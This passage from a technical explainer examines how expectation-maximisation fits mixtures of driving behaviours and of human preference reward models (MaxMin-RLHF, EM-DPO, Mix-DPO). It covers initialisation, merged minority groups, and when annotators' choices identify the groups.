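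A separate test measured PREC's groups by silhouette score, which is higher when users' true preferences are close to those of their own group and far from those of other groups. With 50 labels per user and five groups, PREC scored 0.54. Fitting preference weights to each user separately and then clustering them with k-means scored 0.27, even though this method was given the features that determined users' preferences. With two groups, the scores were almost equal, at 0.64 and 0.62. Clustering individual estimates can therefore be a poor starting point for EM when each person supplies few labels, because those estimates are noisy. EM can improve them by pooling data from similar users.

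### Adding and removing components during the fit

Some methods let the number of components change as EM runs, so a type without a component can still acquire one. The usual rule is the Chinese restaurant process, in which a new customer tends to join a busy table but sometimes starts a new one. If $M_k$ of the other $M-1$ demonstrations belong to component $k$, the prior probabilities for the next demonstration are

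$$\frac{M_k}{M-1+\alpha}\ \text{ for component } k,\qquad \frac{\alpha}{M-1+\alpha}\ \text{ for a new one.}$$

The E-step multiplies these by the likelihood of the demonstration under each component, using random parameters for the new component. The program then samples an assignment from the resulting probabilities and removes any component left empty.

Random assignment can help separate merged types. Suppose 200 drivers belong to the component at 0.50, $\alpha$ is 1, and a new component starts with a left-turn probability drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A driver with 60 left turns has slightly less than a 0.5% chance of starting a new component, so 200 such drivers would start about one per pass through the data. Refitting moves that component towards 0.60, where it fits the second type better than the merged component does. It can then gain drivers over several passes, although its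 small size makes drivers less likely to join it at first.

*Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering* (Rajasekaran, Zhang and Fu, 2017) compared this approach with ordinary EM on a simulated road, using 25 demonstrations of aggressive driving and 25 of evasive driving. Even with the correct K of 2, ordinary EM often put all the demonstrations in one component. The adaptive version began with many components and reduced them to the correct two in fewer than 20 iterations. The paper doesn't report how often ordinary EM failed, but the result is further evidence that EM's success on two equal Gaussians doesn't extend to two reward functions.

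In a more realistic driving simulator, the adaptive version found five groups, of 21, 19, 5, 4 and 1 demonstrations. The two largest matched the intended styles. Rajasekaran and colleagues attribute the others to inconsistent driving by the controller that generated the data. Keeping odd demonstrations out of the main groups is useful, but it makes the number of components an unreliable count of driving styles. The paper proves convergence only to a local optimum.

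*Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues, 2021) uses the same rule with neural reward functions. All components share one network that computes features, and each has its own final layer. The researchers varied the number of true rewards in a gridworld from one to six. Fixing K at 2 or 5 gave worse imitation when K didn't match the number of true rewards, while the adaptive methods were less sensitive to that number. This mainly shows the effect of a wrong K, since the test wasn't designed to separate that effect from search failures at the correct K.

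The choice of $\alpha$ partly replaces the choice of K. Bighashdel and colleagues got the best results with values between 0.5 and 1. Smaller values produced too few components and larger ones too many, and both made imitation worse. Rajasekaran and colleagues got similar results across values from 3 to 10, but low values tended to leave the algorithm stuck early.

### Letting components choose their training data

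In ordinary EM, each demonstration's responsibilities add up to one, so some component has to account for it even if none fits it well. This contributes to the last stage of the failure, in which a component averages over behaviour it can't represent. *Information Maximizing Curriculum* (Blessing, Celik and colleagues, 2023) removes that requirement and lets each component give little weight to data it fits badly. It weights single state–action pairs rather than whole demonstrations.

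With one policy, item $n$ gets a weight proportional to $\pi_\theta(a_n\mid s_n)^{1/\eta}$, and the policy is then refitted to the weighted data. A large $\eta$ weights all items nearly equally, as in ordinary maximum likelihood, while a small $\eta$ concentrates the weight on items the policy already fits well.

As an example, suppose half of the drivers steer to −2 and half to 2 at an obstacle, and the policy is a Gaussian with unit variance and mean $\mu$. Each round of reweighting and refitting gives

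$$\mu_{\text{new}}=2\tanh\!\left(\frac{2\mu}{\eta}\right).$$

Ordinary maximum likelihood would set $\mu$ to 0, and the policy might then drive into the obstacle. With $\eta=1$ and a start at 0.1, the mean moves to 0.39, then 1.32, then 1.98, so the policy learns to pass on one side. With $\eta=5$, the mean returns to 0.

For a mixture, component $k$ gives item $n$ the weight

$$w_{nk}=q_{nk}\,\pi_{\theta_k}(a_n\mid s_n)^{1/\eta},$$

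where $q_{nk}$ is the component's current share of that item. The next E-step sets the new shares to $w_{nk}/\sum_jw_{nj}$. An item that one component already covers gets almost no weight from the others, which discourages duplicates. The objective also rewards spreading the total weight over many items, so that the mixture doesn't ignore most of the data. Blessing and colleagues prove that the objective never falls, with the same local guarantee as EM.

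They compared the method with EM on simulated robot tasks, using 50 components and ten random seeds. Diversity measures how evenly the robot uses the successful ways of doing a task, and its maximum is 1.

| Task | Success, EM | Success, self-chosen data | Diversity, EM | Diversity, self-chosen data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | 67.5% | 85.5% | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Pushing blocks | 45.8% | 52.1% | 0.71 | 0.65 |
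| Table tennis | 72.5% | 87.0% | – | – |

The method succeeded more often on all three tasks, but its block pushing was less diverse. With one or five components, EM averaged over incompatible routes, while the new method kept a high success rate by leaving some routes out. Leaving routes out is acceptable for a robot that needs one safe way past an obstacle, but it is a problem when the aim is to recover expert types, because every component may give little weight to the data from a rare type. The sum $\sum_kw_{nk}$ can help to detect this, since a group of drivers whose actions all have very low sums may be a type that the mixture has missed.

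## Mixtures of reward models learned from human preferences

People who use the same language model often want different answers from it. One annotator may prefer a short reply to a medical question and another a thorough one, but the data usually include only which of two answers each person chose. Most training pipelines fit one reward model to all these choices. A mixture fits a separate reward model to each group of annotators, and EM finds the groups the same way it finds types of taxi driver.

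Most of these methods assign each annotator as a whole, using all the choices that person made. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, train K reward models this way and then use reinforcement learning to fit one language model to them. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, skip the reward models and train K language models, with a method called EM-DPO. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which reads a reward off the change in a language model's probabilities during training:

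$$r_k(x,y)=\beta\,\big[\log\pi_k(y\mid x)-\log\pi_0(y\mid x)\big].$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the model before preference training and $\beta$ is a constant, often 0.1. (The formula leaves out a term that cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt.)

### What a merged minority loses

If EM merges a minority with a larger group, the minority gets no reward model of its own. To measure the effect of pooling two groups, Chakraborty and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to play the annotators. One group wanted answers an elementary-school student could follow, and the other wanted answers only a PhD student in the field could understand. The researchers trained a single reward model on both groups, and the table shows how often it predicted their choices correctly.

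| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

At a ratio of 10:1, the merged model predicts the minority's choices worse than a coin toss would. Most of the damage occurs by 2:1, so a merge can do substantial harm even when the smaller group is fairly large.

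Pooling can also hide how strongly people feel. In an example adapted from *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025), 70% of annotators mildly prefer an answer, with a reward difference of 1, and 30% strongly dislike it, with a difference of −10. The average difference is −2.3, but 51% of the pooled choices favour the answer, so a single Bradley–Terry model gives it a positive reward. Making the minority's dislike stronger hardly changes that percentage, because those annotators already reject the answer almost every time.

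Later training steps can't repair a merge of two groups. MaxMin-RLHF trains its language model to do as well as possible for the worst-off group, and EM-DPO combines its models to limit the largest regret, the reward a group loses by not having its own model. Both methods treat the fitted components as the groups. Suppose the true groups have shares of 45%, 35% and 20%, and EM merges the two smaller ones and duplicates the largest. The smallest group supplies only 36% of the merged component's data, so where the two merged groups disagree equally strongly, the component reflects the larger one's preference. The fairness step therefore can't detect that the smallest group is doing badly.

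The same problem affects how Chidambaram and colleagues measure fairness. On opinion-poll data, their combined model's largest regret was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for a single DPO model. However, they calculate regret for the components that EM found, so a type that EM missed would not appear in their results. Their other dataset has three true types, yet the results list regrets for four groups.

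### How the methods start

| Method | Assignment | One item | Start | Results across starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | Hard | Annotator | Pretrained reward models, with no account of how they differ | None |
| EM-DPO | Soft | Annotator | Copies of one language model with equal weights, plus a k-means grouping | None |
| EM baseline of Aouad and colleagues | Hard | Annotator | Random draws around the single-reward fit | Averages of 20 runs |
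| Mix-DPO, by Bohne and colleagues | Soft | One comparison | Equal weights, with three output layers or three copies of one model | None in the main results |

#### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty and colleagues tested EM on 60 training annotators from two equally large groups. After the fourth iteration, every annotator was in the right cluster, and they report similar results for three different pairs of groups. This is encouraging, but two equally common groups with nearly opposite preferences are about the easiest case for EM, and the closest to the theory for two Gaussians. They varied the group sizes only in their tests of a single reward model, so the experiment doesn't show whether EM would find a minority of one in eleven.

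Their E-step also leaves out the mixture weights and picks the reward model that best predicts an annotator's choices. This makes no difference when the groups are equal in size. When the groups are split 10:1, it ignores the prior odds in favour of the majority, which matters if each annotator has made only a few choices.

#### EM-DPO

The pseudocode for EM-DPO enters the first E-step with K copies of one model and equal weights. Every implicit reward is then zero, so each copy gives both answers a probability of one half and every responsibility is 1/K. Identical copies never separate under EM, and the derivation in the appendix includes no step that makes them differ. However, Chidambaram and colleagues say in their discussion of limitations that they initialise with assignments from k-means. These clusters presumably replace the responsibilities in the first M-step, so that each copy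 trains on different annotators.

The paper doesn't specify what k-means clusters in this step. It also tests a baseline that clusters annotators and then runs DPO on each cluster, and there it represents each annotator by the average embedding of the texts they preferred. If EM-DPO does the same, its initial clusters may partly reflect which questions annotators answered, much as clusters of taxi trips can reflect distance instead of the driver's preferences. Subtracting the embeddings of the rejected texts would remove some of this effect, because both texts answer the same question.

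The main test simulated 1,500 annotators from national opinion polls, with 32 questions each. The table gives the accuracy on each country's choices.

| Method | Britain (15%) | Indonesia (20%) | Mexico (30%) | Pakistan (35%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One DPO model | 68.1% | 73.2% | 75.4% | 75.4% |
| K-means, then DPO | 70.2% | 71.8% | 74.7% | 76.5% |
| EM-DPO | 71.0% | 71.5% | 74.7% | 76.7% |
| DPO with known countries | 70.3% | 74.0% | 73.8% | 77.9% |

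EM-DPO is always within a percentage point of k-means followed by DPO, but it has larger reward margins (the differences in implicit reward between chosen and rejected answers). Its margins also exceed those of the models trained with known countries, which Chidambaram and colleagues take as a sign that EM found structure within countries. However, margins tend to grow as a model moves further from its reference, so they may partly reflect the amount of training.

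The scoring could also hide a merge because it uses whichever fitted model does best for each country, so one model can represent several countries without penalty. It also gives an advantage to methods with more models to choose from. The k-means baseline had two clusters, whereas tuning favoured four components for EM-DPO.

The paper reports no results from other seeds or starting points, although some restarts would have been feasible. One DPO run took about 15 minutes on eight GPUs. If refitting each component takes one such run, five EM iterations with four components would take about five hours, and ten restarts would take about two days.

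#### The baseline in *The Sign Estimator*

Aouad and colleagues estimate a population's average preference without using a mixture. They train a single reward model to agree with as many choices as possible, instead of maximising the likelihood. With unlimited data, this recovers the direction of the mean preference if preferences are spread symmetrically around it. The method has no groups to initialise, but it does not learn a separate reward for a minority.

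The hard EM algorithm from MaxMin-RLHF was run as a baseline on 4,000 simulated annotators with five comparisons each. The annotators came from 200 personas based on real people's survey answers, and each reward was linear in 2,880 features. EM started from random draws around the single-reward estimate, with a variance of 1/2,880 per feature. With so many features, the difference between two such draws is nearly at right angles to any particular disagreement between annotators, so the first assignments of annotators to clusters are close to random.

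A mixture with K = 2 estimated the average better than a single reward model did, but the estimate got worse with K = 3 and K = 5. Aouad and colleagues suggest that dividing the annotators left too little data per component, or possibly that EM converged to spurious stationary points. The first explanation is plausible because each of five equal components would have only about 4,000 comparisons to estimate 2,880 weights. The results can't rule out the second because they are averages over 20 runs, without likelihoods for individual starts.

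#### Mixture versions of DPO

Mix-DPO assigns each comparison separately. Bohne and colleagues tested it on film reviews, with preferences based on positive sentiment, informativeness or grammar. The three components were separate output layers on a shared GPT-2 model, and each started with a mixture weight of one third. Their average responsibilities for the preferences they were matched to ended at about 0.31, 0.34 and 0.35. The assignments had barely moved from equal thirds, although Bohne and colleagues describe the result as specialisation.

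The components generated different reviews. One scored 0.72 for sentiment, while the other two scored 0.62 and 0.63. The researchers also trained three full copies of GPT-2, but they report only the combined scores, so we can't tell whether the copies diverged. The algorithm trains all components on the same batches, which would keep identical copies the same unless something else made them differ.

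MoE-DPO, a version in which the mixture weights depend on the prompt, has a clearer way to break the tie. Before preference training, a classifier learned to tell film prompts from book prompts with about 65% accuracy. The average sentiment score was then 0.639 for films and 0.734 for books, compared with 0.603 and 0.648 for a single DPO model. This works only because the prompt indicates the type, which it would not do if annotators with different preferences all saw the same prompts.

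For larger models, Bohne and colleagues propose penalties that keep responsibilities even at first and make them more concentrated later. This amounts to annealing, because the penalties raise each component's likelihood to a power that grows during training.

### When one choice per annotator is not enough

Even a perfect search can't recover groups that can't be distinguished from the data. In the version of their paper published in 2026, Chidambaram and colleagues show that this can happen when each annotator makes only one choice between two answers, however many annotators there are.

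They assume a linear reward, $r=\theta^\top\phi(x,y)$, where $\theta$ contains one person's preferences. Suppose half of the annotators have preferences $\theta$ and the other half have the exact opposite, $-\theta$. If $z$ is the reward difference between two answers for the first group, the overall choice rate is

$$\tfrac12\sigma(z)+\tfrac12\sigma(-z)=\tfrac12,$$

because $\sigma(-z)=1-\sigma(z)$. The rate is 50% for every pair of answers and for every $\theta$.

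For example, three populations of annotators might judge answers by length and formality. In the first, half of the annotators have a weight of 2 on length and the other half have −2. The second is split in the same way over formality. In the third, everyone is indifferent to both. Short, medium and long answers have lengths of −1, 0 and 1 and are equally formal. Casual, neutral and formal answers have the same three values for formality and are equally long.

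| Observation | Divided over length | Divided over formality | Indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice rate for any pair of answers | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Medium chosen from short, medium and long | 12% | 33% | 33% |
| Neutral chosen from casual, neutral and formal | 33% | 12% | 33% |
| Same annotator, two medium–long pairs, same length chosen twice | 79% | 50% | 50% |

One binary choice per annotator is not enough to determine whether people disagree or what they disagree about. A single choice from three options can be enough to determine both, because annotators who care strongly about length rarely choose the medium-length answer.

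#### Why a third option helps

Suppose an annotator chooses from $n$ options, and let $c_i$ be the reward of option $i$ minus the average reward of all the options. For small differences, the probability of choosing option $i$ is approximately

$$\frac1n\left[1+c_i+\tfrac12\left(c_i^2-\overline{c^2}\right)\right],$$

where $\overline{c^2}$ is the average of $c_j^2$ over the options. When we average over two opposing groups, the $c_i$ term cancels but the squared terms do not. With two options, $c_1=-c_2$, so both squares equal their average and the last term vanishes. With three options it usually remains, and it shows how strongly people care even when their preferences cancel on average.

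Chidambaram and colleagues restate a positive result from a 2012 paper by Fox and colleagues. With unlimited annotators, one choice per annotator from at least three options is enough to identify any mix of linear preferences whose moments do not grow too quickly. The options' features must vary freely around zero, and annotators' preferences must be independent of which options they see. The theorem doesn't extend to neural reward models, and it gives no method for finding the mix.

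#### How far the negative result reaches

For each set of preferences $\theta$, binary choice rates can reveal the share of annotators with $\theta$ minus the share with $-\theta$, but not how many people belong to equal and opposite groups. If there are finitely many types, none indifferent and no two exactly opposed, these differences add up to 100% of the population. That leaves no room for a hidden pair of opposing groups, so binary choices determine the mix, provided the features vary freely around zero. In practice, identifying types that are nearly opposite would still take an enormous amount of data.

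Chidambaram and colleagues tested the difficult case with three artificial personalities. Two were exact opposites, with 30% of annotators each, and the third had the other 40%. Each annotator made one choice between phrases such as "act wild and crazy". Binary choices could not distinguish the two opposite groups, together 60% of the population, from people who were indifferent.

| Method | Personality 1 | Personality 2 (its opposite) | Personality 3 |
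|---|---|---|---|
| One DPO model | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM-DPO, two options | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, three options | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| DPO with known personalities | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

A third option raised accuracy for the two opposing personalities, as the theory would suggest. The paper describes EM-DPO with three options as the best method on both accuracy and reward margins, but for the third personality it was less accurate than a single DPO model. For the first two, its accuracy was still about 18 percentage points below that of the models with known personalities. Those models had more data, which may explain part of the gap. A poor start or too few EM iterations could also have contributed, and without restarts we can't separate these causes.

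#### What a second label changes

Two binary choices from the same annotator also resolve the ambiguity. In the population divided over length, someone who prefers the longer answer once will probably do so again, so 79% of annotators choose the longer answer both times or the shorter answer both times. Counting how often a taxi driver takes the main road at two junctions works the same way.

The rates for pairs of choices give the share of annotators with $\theta$ plus the share with $-\theta$, which the rates for single choices do not give. Under the same linear model and with enough variety in the pairs, the two kinds of rates together determine any mix of finitely many types. A third option is therefore necessary only if each annotator makes just one choice.

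Chidambaram and colleagues also consider many labels per annotator, but ask when the labels determine that person's own $\theta$. This takes at least as many comparisons as there are reward weights. With the 2,880 features used by Aouad and colleagues, each annotator would need to make at least 2,880 comparisons. Recovering the mix takes only two comparisons per annotator because the program can combine evidence from many people.

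However, the program must keep each annotator's labels together. If it computes responsibilities separately for each comparison and uses fixed weights, as Mix-DPO does, it treats every label as if it came from a different person. Opposing groups are then again impossible to identify, even if each annotator provided hundreds of labels.

### Few labels and hard assignments

Two labels may be enough to identify the mixture in theory, but hard EM can still estimate it wrongly. In Aouad and colleagues' data, the probability of choosing a given answer differs by about ten percentage points on average between two random personas. Suppose that two equally common groups choose the longer answer 55% and 45% of the time, and that each annotator makes five such comparisons.

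Hard EM assigns everyone who chose the longer answer at least three times to one component and everyone else to the other. Even with the true probabilities, this classifies only 59% of annotators correctly. After refitting, the components' probabilities of choosing the longer answer are 69% and 31%, which greatly exaggerates the disagreement. Refitting doesn't change the assignments, so the algorithm stops.

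If every annotator is indifferent, the same procedure also gives 69% and 31%. Hard EM therefore fits two opposing groups whether or not they exist, and more annotators or a better initialisation would not help. With one choice per annotator, the estimated probabilities of choosing the longer answer become 100% and 0%.

Soft EM can recover the correct probabilities of 55% and 45% with unlimited data, but it is slow. When the components start nearly identical, the difference between them grows by only 4% per round. If they start at 51% and 49%, five rounds bring them to about 51.2% and 48.8%. EM-DPO ran for five rounds. Its opinion-poll experiment had 32 labels per annotator, which makes separation faster, but its personality experiment had only one.

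Soft and hard EM differ little when each annotator supplies many labels, but the choice between them may matter as much as the starting point when annotators label only a few answers.

### Separating a failed search from missing information

Running EM several times on the same data helps to show what went wrong.

| Pattern across runs | Likely problem | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| One run has a clearly higher likelihood than the others | The other runs stopped at poor optima | Better starts or more restarts |
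| Runs have equal likelihoods but different groups, even with many more annotators | The choices don't identify the groups | More labels per annotator, or three options |
| A larger K raises the training likelihood but predicts new annotators worse | Too little data for each component | Fewer components, or shared parameters |

The example with opposing groups shows why the second pattern appears. If each annotator makes one binary choice, a fit with equal weights and preferences $\theta$ and $-\theta$ gives every choice a probability of one half, whatever $\theta$ is. Soft EM starts at the best attainable likelihood and doesn't move, so restarts with different values of $\theta$ would produce different answers with the same likelihood.

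To test the third pattern, the program can compute an annotator's responsibilities from some of their labels and use them to predict the rest. Predicting unseen choices by annotators already in the training data is easier, so it could make an overfitted mixture look better than it is.

On simulated data, a run started from the true types can also show whether the data contain enough information to identify them. If it fits no better than runs that found different groups, the data can't show which groups are right. None of the preference experiments described here reports this check. It would be especially useful for the EM baseline of Aouad and colleagues, where a poor search and too little data are both possible.

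### The dispute over guarantees

Chidambaram and colleagues claim that EM-DPO has better theoretical guarantees than the hard clustering in MaxMin-RLHF, while Shirali and colleagues, in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), say that EM lacks guarantees. Both claims are right because they concern different properties.

Soft and hard EM each increase their own objective and can stop at a poor local optimum, so neither has an advantage in the search itself.

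Soft EM has a better objective than hard EM. If the choices identify the mix and the model is correct, the fit with the highest likelihood approaches the truth as the number of annotators grows. The best hard EM fit may not, as the example with 69% and 31% shows. This supports Chidambaram and colleagues, but it doesn't guarantee that EM will find the best fit.

On that question, Shirali and colleagues have the stronger case. The theorems on how close a start must be cover Gaussians, regressions and a few other simple models, but not mixtures of language models. Chidambaram and colleagues prove no convergence result for EM-DPO and leave that to future research. They acknowledge that it is sensitive to its start and may converge to saddle points. The spectral start for mixtures of rankings has a proof, but only for complete rankings.

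In EM-DPO, the guarantee that the likelihood never falls depends on the implementation. EM-DPO trains each model with small gradient steps on batches of data, so an M-step could make the fit worse. The pseudocode also leaves $\beta$ out of the choice probabilities, although the appendix includes it and the experiments set it to 0.1. For two answers whose log-ratios differ by 5, the probability of the preferred one is 0.99 without $\beta$ and 0.62 with $\beta$ set to 0.1. If only one of the E-step and M-step included $\beta$, the two steps would use different likelihoods, and the usual proof would not apply.

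Chidambaram and colleagues give a guarantee for one way of combining the finished models. After $T$ rounds, the largest regret is within order $\log K\,\log T/T$ of the lowest that any weighted combination of those models can achieve. The guarantee assumes that EM's groups are correct, so it does not protect a minority that EM has merged with a larger group.
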